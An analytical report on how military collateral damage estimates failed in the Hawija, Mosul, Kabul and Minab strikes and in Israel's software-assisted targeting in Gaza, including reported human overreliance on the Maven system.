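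A Dutch operations officer recalled telling the defence minister that month that 400 buildings had been destroyed. The US military considers it "more likely than not" that 70 civilians died. In a 2026 letter to parliament, the Dutch government put the number of civilian casualties at 70 or more. The Red Cross had passed on an unconfirmed report of 170 deaths in June 2015. The commission thought an exact count was impossible, partly because nobody knows how many displaced people were in the zone.

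The US investigation ended in August 2015. The investigating officer found that the strike had probably caused civilian casualties but had been lawful and proportionate. He wrote that the planners had understood the risk of secondary explosions and had reduced it by following procedure. He called this explosion "exceptional" because the damage from thirteen other recent strikes on bomb factories would not have led anyone to expect it. Dutch prosecutors also concluded that the Dutch could not have foreseen the harm, and decided by February 2018 not to investigate further.

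The commission found no clear explanation of how the US commander had weighed the risk. A military adviser to PAX, who used to head high-value targeting at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told the commission that not knowing the quantity of explosives was "immaterial", because the planners had not taken the explosives into account. The officer who defended the calculation told the US investigators that nobody could have foreseen the size of the blast, but he conceded that it was unreasonable to expect no collateral damage from bombing a car-bomb factory with other buildings so close.

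In May 2020 the Dutch defence minister gave parliament a different account, writing that experts had made an additional assessment of possible secondary explosions, based on the estimated quantity of explosives. The commission found no sign that anyone had estimated the quantity before the attack. It also spent a year and a half asking for F-16 footage from the morning after the attack. The Dutch government's formal response to the inquiry, *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), is dated 14 March 2025. Thirteen days later the defence minister disclosed that the footage had turned up at Leeuwarden air base.

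### Two snipers in Mosul

On the morning of 17 March 2017, two Islamic State snipers were firing at Iraqi counterterrorism troops from a two-storey house in al-Jadida, a district of west Mosul. An Iraqi air controller asked for a strike, and the coalition's approval authority in Erbil agreed. The strike was one of about 80 in the city that day, 12 of them in al-Jadida, according to Air Force Times' *U.S. military* (2017).

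A US aircraft dropped a single GBU-38, a guided bomb that carried 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of explosive, according to The New Arab's *US Mosul airstrike 'killed at least 105 Iraqi civilians'*. The coalition's headquarters, CJTF-OIR (2017), called the bomb the most appropriate and proportionate way to stop the snipers while limiting other damage. Its announcement of the findings contains no casualty estimate, but the people who approved the strike seem to have expected damage to the top floor, two dead snipers and no dead civilians. Neither the coalition nor the Iraqi troops knew that civilians were inside, and the bomb went off on the top floor, with its own effects confined to that floor.

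The house collapsed. The snipers died, along with 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four people in a neighbouring building. Another 36 people with a reported connection to the house remained missing. Airwars notes that the United States had made no comparable admission until the Pentagon's account of the Yemen strikes.

The coalition's investigators concluded that Islamic State had put a large amount of explosives in a house full of civilians and then fired on the Iraqi troops from it. They found residues typical of the group's explosives that did not match the contents of a GBU-38 bomb. Their weapons and structural experts modelled the collapse and found that the damage was away from where the bomb hit and greater than it could have caused. According to WLRN's *Pentagon Blames 105 Civilian Deaths From Mosul Strike On 'Secondary Explosion'* (2017), the Pentagon said its personnel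 "could not have predicted" the presence of the residents.

Amnesty International had accused the coalition of taking too few precautions in Mosul, giving civilians no safe way out and using overly powerful munitions. Its crisis adviser Donatella Rovera acknowledged that there was "no easy option", because Islamic State had stopped people from leaving before the fighting began. Connecticut Public (2017) also reports that, within weeks of the strike, Iraqi and US officials said they would slow the offensive and bomb less.

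The complaint about powerful munitions suggests another possible cause of the collapse. If the bomb alone brought the house down, the coalition misjudged its own weapon. The evidence against this comes from the coalition's own investigation, so outsiders have good reason to want to test it. The residues show that other explosives were present, but not how much damage they did. The place where the structure failed is stronger evidence, if the modelling was sound. Whatever caused the collapse, the coalition had approved the strike without knowing about the people downstairs.

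### Why a better weapon model would not have helped

The estimates for Hawija and Mosul had the same weakness, although US planners had months to study Hawija and the request in Mosul came from troops under fire. Planners mark out a collateral hazard area based on how far the weapon's effects reach, and count as casualties either all or a quarter of the civilians they believe to be in the affected area.

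If planners believe that there are no civilians in a building, their estimate of civilian deaths there will be zero however they calculate it. If something in the building explodes with more force than the bomb, the blast can reach beyond the area they mapped and may kill people they never counted.

Perfect predictions of each bomb's blast at Hawija would have improved the forecast for the buildings 12 to 15 metres away, but hundreds of others were destroyed. The heaviest bomb did not explode, so a perfect prediction of the weapons' own effects would have shown less damage than the planners expected and made the overall estimate less accurate. The first plan, which used five heavier bombs, would probably have set off the explosives too.

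According to the coalition, the bomb used in Mosul behaved much as expected. The investigators used their modelling of the bomb to help argue that something else had destroyed the house. A more exact model beforehand would only have made the people approving the strike more confident that the lower floors were safe.

The missing information was the quantity of explosives in the warehouses and the number of people in and around the targets. Another US targeting officer told the Hawija investigators that when planners know how much explosive is at a site, the Pentagon's office for countering improvised bombs can help estimate the blast. That office had studied the Hawija site, but its purpose was to confirm that the site was a car-bomb factory.

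The Pentagon also had a procedure for targets containing chemical, biological or radiological material. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition of the instruction, assigned one agency to model the plume that could escape if a strike hit such material. Central Command representatives told the commission that planners brought in such experts for sensitive targets like chemical plants, but a car-bomb factory in a town did not count as one.

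### Could anyone have foreseen it?

For Hawija, the defence is convincing about the size of the explosion. Nobody had reported the quantity of explosives at the site, and years later one of the Dutch pilots was still surprised that Islamic State had kept so much in one place. The explosives may also have arrived late. Several people said tanker trucks had reached the site shortly before the attack. The Iraqi informant said one had come about a day and a half before it, but he did not know what the truck was carrying. The commission could not establish what had exploded.

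The defence is much weaker when used to justify an estimate of zero. The planners knew they were bombing a store of explosives near homes. They could not calculate how bad a secondary explosion would be, but they could have told the commander that one was possible and might reach the homes.

The investigating officer's thirteen uneventful strikes don't rule this out. Some took place after Hawija, so the planners could not have relied on them. Thirteen is also a small number. If one strike in ten on such a factory ended in disaster, thirteen in a row would still pass without one about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). Central Command made a better argument to the commission when it called Hawija an outlier among a huge number of strikes on bomb factories in Iraq and Afghanistan. But its representatives gave no figures, and the relevant comparison is with factories that had homes nearby.

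Even a small chance of an explosion that would kill 70 people could have mattered. If planners had put that chance at one in a hundred, the expected number of deaths would have been 0.7, and at one in ten it would have been seven. An estimate of zero would have been right only if such an explosion was practically impossible. Nobody had the data to choose between the 0.7 and the seven, which is a reason to show a commander both.

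Commanders cannot weigh deaths that the estimate leaves out, although one who knew of the risk might still have attacked. Jumaa Inad, who commanded Iraqi forces in the region and later became defence minister, told the commission that he would have approved the strike even if he had foreseen the result, because the target was too important. His reasoning is harder to accept because the Americans judged that destroying the target would "moderately degrade" car-bomb production.

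In Mosul, the coalition has a stronger case about the explosives, since nothing in its published findings suggests that anyone had reported them beforehand. Its case about the residents is weaker. It may have had no way of telling that this particular house was full, but Rovera's remark suggests that Islamic State was known to have kept civilians in the city. If one building in fifty sheltered a large group, and each of the 80 or so strikes that day hit a different building chosen without regard to who was inside, one or two strikes would be expected to hit a crowded building. The coalition could therefore have expected to hit one sooner or later, even though it could not have known which, and waiting to find out would have left Iraqi soldiers under fire.

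After Hawija, the investigating officer recommended that planners treat bomb factories in populated areas as sensitive targets, which need approval at a higher level. He also recommended closer checks wherever a secondary explosion was likely, possibly including specific intelligence on the type and quantity of explosives. The coalition's new commander, Sean MacFarland, accepted the second recommendation in September 2015 and asked his staff to study the first. The British began to estimate how much explosive a target might contain from the volume of the building. This probably exaggerates the danger of a half-empty warehouse, but it gives planners a figure above zero. The commission also found an American file from February 2016 on another car-bomb factory. Planners expected no civilian casualties or damage to other buildings, though someone had added a warning that secondary explosions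 were possible.

These changes would probably not have stopped the strike in al-Jadida. The coalition knew the house there only as a position two snipers were firing from, so it had no reason to apply the checks for a bomb factory.

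## The strikes on a Kabul family in 2021 and a Minab school in 2026

In Hawija and Mosul, planners correctly identified the targets as a car-bomb factory and a house with two snipers in it. But in Kabul on 29 August 2021, US forces mistook an aid worker's car for a car bomb. In the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, they mistook a primary school for part of a naval base, according to the preliminary findings of a military investigation. The two strikes killed at least 167 people.

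A collateral damage estimate doesn't account for the chance that the target has been misidentified. Planners first decide, yes or no, whether they have positive identification, and then estimate the harm to everyone else nearby. If they answer yes when they are only fairly sure of the target, the estimate doesn't include that doubt. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a 2009 instruction that most collateral damage incidents came from misidentification.

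### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber from Islamic State's Afghan branch had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, where US forces were finishing their evacuation. Commanders expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, later said there had been more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. A white Toyota Corolla appeared in them repeatedly, but the model was so common in Kabul that this did little to identify a specific car.

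On the morning of 29 August, drone crews were watching a compound that analysts had linked to the group when a white Corolla stopped there. The crews followed it for about eight hours, with up to six drones. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, 43, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, a California aid organisation. In September 2021, reporters for The New York Times pieced together Ahmadi's day from interviews with colleagues and footage from the organisation's security cameras. Their account differs from the military's at every step:

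| What the crews saw | How the military read it | What Ahmadi was probably doing |
|---|---|---|
| A morning stop at a compound | A visit to an Islamic State safe house | Collecting a laptop from the home of the charity's country director |
| A black bag changing hands | Possibly a bomb, like the one at the airport | Carrying the laptop |
| Repeated stops across the city | A roundabout route to avoid notice | Driving colleagues and asking at a police station for permission to hand out food |
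| Men loading heavy containers | Explosives going into the car | Taking water home from the office |
| The car pulling into a courtyard a few kilometres from the airport | A staging point for an attack | Coming home from work |

Before the strike, the crew scanned the courtyard and saw one man come to meet the car. The commander judged with "reasonable certainty" that no women, children or other non-combatants would die, in effect an estimate of zero civilian deaths. A single Hellfire missile hit the car shortly before five in the afternoon and killed ten civilians: Ahmadi, a grown son, a cousin and seven children, the youngest about two years old. Relatives said the children had run out to greet Ahmadi.

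Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and announced his findings that November. He said the drone footage shows a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer would have to be looking for the child to notice. CNN had reported in September that the CIA warned of civilians, possibly including children, but only after the launch, seconds before impact.

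The collateral damage estimate missed the child. A slower scan of the courtyard might have raised the estimated civilian casualties from zero to one or more, and the commander could have waited. But a commander who was sure that the car carried a bomb might have accepted some risk to bystanders, given what the last bomb had done. Even with a perfect headcount, the estimate would still have counted Ahmadi as a militant.

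According to Central Command's own investigation, analysts saw signs of possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead. Azmat Khan obtained the investigation for The New York Times through a lawsuit and reported on it in January 2023. Central Command's first public statement mentioned no indications of civilian casualties. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous" three days later. McKenzie acknowledged on 17 September that it had been a mistake, a week after the newspaper published its reconstruction of Ahmadi's day.

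### Why the evidence looked stronger than it was

Said blamed the strike on confirmation bias, errors in execution and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. The crews believed the Corolla had come from a safe house, so when the footage showed a man loading containers, they thought he was loading explosives.

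By late afternoon the strike team seemed to have about five pieces of evidence against the driver. A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a count can be. Suppose the team starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the driver is a bomber, or odds of 1 to 9, and assumes that each of five observations is twice as likely if he is one. Each observation then doubles the odds, bringing them to 32 to 9, or 78 percent.

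But people all over Kabul carried bags and water containers that month. If each observation is only 1.1 times as likely for a bomber as for an innocent driver, the odds rise to about 1.6 to 9, and the suspicion to only 15 percent. The footage is the same in both cases, and only the team's estimate of how often an innocent driver would do these things has changed. Someone who already suspects the driver is likely to guess too low.

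The five observations also depended on one another. The route looked evasive because the driver seemed to have visited a safe house, and the containers looked dangerous because of the bag and the route. If analysts were wrong about the compound, most of the other observations gave little reason for suspicion. Said thought the error probably began there. The intelligence about an attack may have been sound, but analysts tied it to the wrong house, and the crews never found the Corolla they should have been following.

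Eight hours of surveillance could have been a safeguard if someone had been looking for signs that this was the wrong car. Ahmadi spent much of the day at the office of an American aid organisation, which somebody could have looked up. But the team was looking for signs of an attack, and almost anyone would do a few suspicious-looking things in eight hours, so a longer watch mostly gave the team more chances to see something odd.

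The bias continued after the strike, when officials said a large secondary explosion had shown there were explosives in the car. The military later thought a propane or gas tank was the more likely cause.

Said's recommendations included steps to counter confirmation bias in strike teams, such as assigning someone to challenge the identification. This would probably help most if the challenger saw the footage before hearing what the others thought it showed. A sceptic who joins in the eighth hour and is briefed on the safe house, the bag and the evasive route starts with the same belief as the rest of the team.

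Said found no violation of the law of war and called the strike an honest mistake, made under pressure by people who believed an attack was imminent. Steven Kwon, the head of Ahmadi's organisation, called the review deeply disappointing and inadequate. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

### What a wrong target does to the numbers

Suppose planners expect a strike to harm one civilian if they have identified the target correctly, and 20 if they have not. The commander sees an estimate of 1. If there is a 10 percent chance that the identification is wrong, the expected harm is actually

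*0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9*

which is almost three times the stated figure. Most of it (2.0 of the 2.9) comes from the possibility that the estimate leaves out.

This changes which precautions are worth most. A smaller bomb might halve the harm around a correctly identified target but do nothing for the people in a wrongly identified one. It would reduce the expected harm from 2.9 to 2.45. More checking that halves the chance of error, from 10 to 5 percent, would reduce it to 1.95. Planners who look only at the estimate would choose the smaller bomb, because it cuts the estimate from 1 to 0.5 and the extra checking doesn't change it.

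The same error also reduces the expected benefit, because destroying the wrong building gains nothing. If the right target is worth 10 on some scale, a 10 percent chance of error lowers the strike's expected value to 9. The expected harm per unit of advantage then rises from 0.1 to about 0.32. A commander who treats the identification as certain therefore underestimates the harm and overestimates the advantage when judging proportionality.

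The Kabul strike was harder to judge than this example, because a real car bomb could have killed many more people than the missile did. Under the sliding scale that Schmitt and Schauss describe, even a commander who put the chance of a bomb at 50 percent might have thought the strike justified. Adil Haque's minimum standard would have ruled it out, because it requires the evidence to clearly favour the target being lawful. Under either standard, a strike on the wrong Corolla would not prevent an attack by the car that carried the bomb.

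### The school at Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day. Staff announced that the school was closing and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Many of the bereaved parents had half an hour or less between that call and the strike, according to Airwars (2026), which compiled dozens of accounts. Several witnesses put the first missile between 11:16 and 11:20, with a second soon after, though other accounts mention three.

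Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The county prosecutor's final count, published in April, was 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from the pharmacy next door and a six-month-old fetus. Iranian state media and officials gave higher figures of 168 and 175 early on, and news reports were still repeating 168 or more in July. The lower counts seem much more reliable because investigators matched them to names, and because two counts made by different methods nearly agree. Some families had to wait for DNA tests, which helps explain why the first totals were inaccurate.

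President Trump at first blamed Iran. Video from the day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake. Officers at Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose "target coding" still labelled the building as military.

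That is the closest thing to an official finding available, and it became public through anonymous officials. According to Cohen's July article for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a general from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's report in April, and the command then held on to it. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed more examination. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) recounts an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be published at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them since.

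A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Slow detection therefore doesn't explain the delay. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which pointed to US responsibility. Commanders did not order the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this omission unprecedented for a notable strike, while the US official said the independent investigation had replaced the third stage. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with those involved, although officers still planning strikes on Iran could have learned from them.

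### A label ten years out of date

Anyone with access to commercial satellite images could have followed the building's change of use. News organisations and officials have since put together this sequence:

- Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to early 2016 at the latest.
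- By 2017, Google Earth showed an outdoor play area.
- By 2018, images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.
- In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system with no link to the main target database.
- In February 2026, the target data still described a military building.

The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

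The imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls were already painted and the pitch was already there. Old imagery is therefore probably not the whole explanation. An analyst who looked carefully at a clear image from 2019 had a fair chance of recognising a school, as one analyst did that year. The label was older than the imagery, and the people who reviewed the site may have interpreted what they saw to fit the label. No published finding establishes this, but it would be the same mistake as in Kabul, made during desk reviews over several years.

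According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked Hegseth in a July letter why the military kept revalidating the school as a target after the 2019 warning. If the reviewers all started from the same record and never saw the analyst's note, their repeated approvals added little assurance that the target was valid, as at Hawija.

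The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which was more concerned with Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

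The mistake was still avoidable. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check the target against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Cohen reports that senior commanders approved strikes, including this one, after bypassing database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which also draws on CNN's reporting, the alerts appeared inside the Pentagon's target-development platform.

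US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this check on the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for first-day strikes would be unthinkable. There was time to do it, because the school was a fixed target and, according to the Israeli military, Israel and the United States spent thousands of hours preparing their target lists.

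The legal case against the Minab strike looks stronger than the case against the Kabul one, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target depends on the circumstances, and the team in Kabul thought it had hours or less. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. If commanders did dismiss explicit warnings, it is hard to see why heeding them was not feasible. The Pentagon has not publicly answered that charge, and its investigators may have found circumstances that the leaks omit.

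Nobody has established publicly whether the school was on the no-strike list of protected places. Several people told the Washington Post that it was on a target list. If it was also on the no-strike list, someone failed to compare the two lists or overrode the conflict. If it wasn't, the US military had never formally recorded it as a school, and a check against the no-strike list would have found nothing wrong. The second possibility fits better with what officials have said about the database, but that is an inference.

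It is also unclear what the military thought it was hitting. One person told the Washington Post that the target list identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area and couldn't say whether the missile had missed it or planners had confused the two buildings. The later reports that the school itself was labeled a military site make a stray missile less likely. No casualty estimate for the strike is public. If planners believed the building was a naval facility, they had little reason to count anyone inside as a civilian, let alone about 150 people.

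The military had made this kind of mistake before, in 1999, when a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the CIA's workforce was spread too thin.

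### What part AI played

US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning platform, to prepare the Iran campaign. According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Claude, Anthropic's language model, powers part of Maven. Reports differ on what Claude did. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that it does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers find points of interest.

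In March, officials told The New York Times that people were to blame for the error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. A former senior defence official made a similar point, telling the Washington Post that the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades and that it would be surprising if this site had not already been among them.

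The account changed in September, when Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, reported that investigators now listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) repeated Bloomberg's report under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes well beyond what Bloomberg reported. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI or formally accepted responsibility for the strike.

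According to a Chinese news article on the same report, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

The March and September accounts are compatible. Maven may have had nothing to do with the school being on the target list and still have contributed to the strike, if people checked less because they thought the software was checking for them. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions doesn't rule this out, because a person can approve every target while assuming that a colleague or the software has already confirmed what it is.

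The report about Maven is harder to reconcile with CNN's account of the ignored warnings. A better automatic warning might have saved the school if Maven displayed no alert about old data and staff took its absence as reassurance, but not if alerts appeared on screen and commanders dismissed them. Both accounts could be true, since the alerts may have been in a different system from the one staff relied on. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. That seems worth doing, and it would probably have caught the mistake, but only if a commander in a hurry had to resolve the conflict before approving the strike.

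The accuracy of the target database matters more when a force strikes faster. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, a force that strikes ten targets a week will hit a wrong one about every ten weeks, while a force that strikes 1,000 on the first day should expect to hit ten wrong ones before anyone has time to learn from the first. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Washington Post that supplying current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do targeting work.

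## Casualty estimates in Israel's Gaza campaign

From October 2023, the Israeli military attacked hundreds of targets a day in Gaza and reportedly left much of the counting of civilians to software. Intelligence officers told journalists that a program took the number of people who had lived in a building before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have fled. If 20 people had lived in a building and the military judged the area 75 percent evacuated, the estimate would be five people. The military says it used several methods and assessed every target individually.

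The campaign followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took around 250 hostages. By 10 November Israel had struck 15,000 targets, according to military figures in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine. The daily rate was about three times that of the 11-day war in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI-based system produced 100 a day in 2021.

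Most public information about the software comes from people who used it and spoke anonymously. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who served in the war. For an investigation in December 2024, The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. According to Country News, The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for an investigation that same month, including more than 25 who helped to select and vet targets. People who agree to such interviews may be unusually critical of what they saw, though some of +972's sources defended the software.

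### What each program did

- *Lavender* scored people. It gave almost every resident of Gaza a number from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group.
- *The Gospel* (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings and other fixed targets, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and the family homes of suspected militants.
- *Where's Daddy?* tracked phones and alerted an officer when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home.
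- *Occupancy software* estimated how many civilians were in a building or an area.

The division between the programs was less clear in practice. The Washington Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that drew on the other programs' estimates, while +972 treats it mainly as the program for buildings. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that all of them were decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons.

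### From a district's phones to one building

In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time checking how many people were in a house, and the target file listed the number of civilians they expected a strike to kill. After 7 October, the officers told +972 Magazine, a program did most of this by multiplication:

*people in the building = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood's residents still there*

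The program based the first number on the size of the building and a list of its residents. For the building with 20 residents, the result is 20 × 0.25 = 5. A family of seven would count as 1.75 people, and one officer recalled figures that were not whole numbers. The decimals came from the multiplication. The officers said that, to save time, nobody watched the homes to check whether the figure was right.

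A soldier described a related method to The Washington Post. His unit had orders to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, treated that count as the number of people in the district, and divided it by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb.

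Other people told the newspaper that the software combined phone data with image recognition on drone footage, which could reveal more about a particular place. The New York Times found that the military relied on a "crude statistical model", according to a Reuters summary carried by Nukta. These accounts may describe different units or different weeks of the war.

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what may be some of the underlying data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, where the military had apparently posted it by mistake. The data split Gaza into 620 blocks and gave each block's population, the movements of its civilians and the number of attacks so far. Officers had shown journalists a live map with the same number of sections in October 2023. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so an average block held roughly 3,700.

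The population figures matched a census about ten years old. If the program used them without an update, its starting count left out every child under about ten. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it.

### Why an area average says little about one house

Suppose 75 percent of the people have left a neighbourhood of 100 buildings that had 20 residents each. Families tend to leave or stay together, so 75 buildings may be empty and 25 full. The program estimates five people in each building, which gives the correct total of 500 but the wrong number for every building.

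These errors would not cancel out over many strikes, because the military did not pick buildings at random. According to +972's sources, it preferred to attack suspected militants at home and waited for an alert that they had arrived. A man is more likely to go home to a house where his family still lives than to an empty one. If the strikes hit only the 25 full buildings, each is estimated to hold five people but actually holds 20, so the predicted total is a quarter of the true one.

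People who flee their homes also add to the number of people in the buildings where they take shelter. If the residents of two bombed buildings move in with relatives in a third building of the same size, that building holds 60 people while its estimate stays at five. Such crowding becomes more likely as bombing destroys more buildings. One officer told +972 that the Israeli military had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

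On 31 October 2023, a strike destroyed the al-Mohandseen building in Nuseirat, in the part of Gaza to which Israel had told people to flee. Residents said the building was sheltering displaced families, and journalists estimated that more than 150 people died. The military has not made its casualty estimate for the strike public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accounted for the people who had moved in.

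Phone data also cannot show whether a person has left an area or their phone battery has died. Israel had cut the power lines into Gaza, the only power station had stopped for lack of fuel, and bombing had badly damaged the telephone network. Human Rights Watch adds that locating phones from cell towers is imprecise even when the network works.

The soldier who described the traffic light said it also did not account for children without phones. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, or about 45 for every 100 residents. Without a correction, a district would score 45 percent with everyone at home. It would turn green once about 45 percent of its phones had left, run out of power or lost their connection, when more than half of the residents might still be there. Engineers may have built in a correction that the soldier didn't know about.

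Some errors make the count too high. A family that leaves after the latest update is still partly counted, and a person with two phones may be counted twice. But power cuts and broken networks affected whole districts at once, making them look emptier than they were.

The obvious remedy was to check the house before striking. The soldier said that without AI the military might have phoned people to see if they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock in the early days. Spending one extra person-hour on each of the roughly 430 daily targets would have taken about 54 eight-hour shifts a day. A staff shortage therefore doesn't seem enough to explain why so many homes reportedly went unchecked, though drones may have been scarcer than people. Skipping those checks also bears on the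 legal duty of precaution.

### Lavender's 90 percent

The occupancy estimate rested on the assumption that someone in the house was a lawful target, and for junior militants that assumption often depended on Lavender. Engineers gave the program data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably used "positive unlabeled learning", which trains software on confirmed examples of one group and on people whose status is unknown.

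Characteristics that raised a person's score reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The UN counted 1.7 million displaced people in Gaza within the first two months of the war, so most civilians had also changed address, and a move was probably a weaker sign of militancy than it might be in peacetime. It is not publicly known whether engineers adjusted the program for this.

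The alleged error rate of about 10 percent comes from an internal check that the officers described to +972. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and concluded that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. By their account, the army then let officers act on the program's lists without looking at the evidence behind each name.

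The result depends more on what the staff counted as "affiliated" than on the size of the sample. With 300 people, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

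Officers also changed the score at which a person became a target. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. If, for example, 10,000 people score above the tested threshold and 1,000 of them are mistakes, the error rate is 10 percent. If lowering the threshold adds 5,000 names, 40 percent of them wrong, the error rate for the whole list rises to 20 percent, although people may still quote the 10 percent from the test.

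Four of the officers said the list had about 37,000 names at its longest. A ten percent error rate would mean 3,700 people were listed by mistake, but the actual number could be quite different because nobody has said which threshold the sample tested. Not every name on the list led to a strike.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women. This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The Washington Post's sources said vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. They said the military at first cut the required pieces of human intelligence from two to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers skipped corroboration.

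The testimony also conflicts on timing. One officer told +972 that the army stopped mass bombing of junior militants after only a week or two to save munitions. Others said the army gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and described strikes based on them after that. The sources said that by April 2024 the army was no longer mass-producing such targets.

B. also defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, since human analysts under pressure make terrible mistakes too, as the Kabul strike showed. But nobody has published an error rate for analysts working without Lavender, so the comparison rests on his impression. The army could also have used both, by having an analyst examine the evidence for each name the program produced.

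### How many civilians commanders could accept

The reports agree that the army raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each target. The figures come from different kinds of sources:

- *15 or 20 for a junior militant.* Each figure comes from an anonymous intelligence officer who spoke to +972. The New York Times, drawing on its much larger set of interviews, reported that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the number at about 15.
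- *Five for a junior militant, for a time.* B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again.
- *More than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander.* Intelligence officers told +972 that the army approved this on several occasions. B. recalled knowing in advance that a strike on a battalion commander in December 2023 would kill over 100 civilians.
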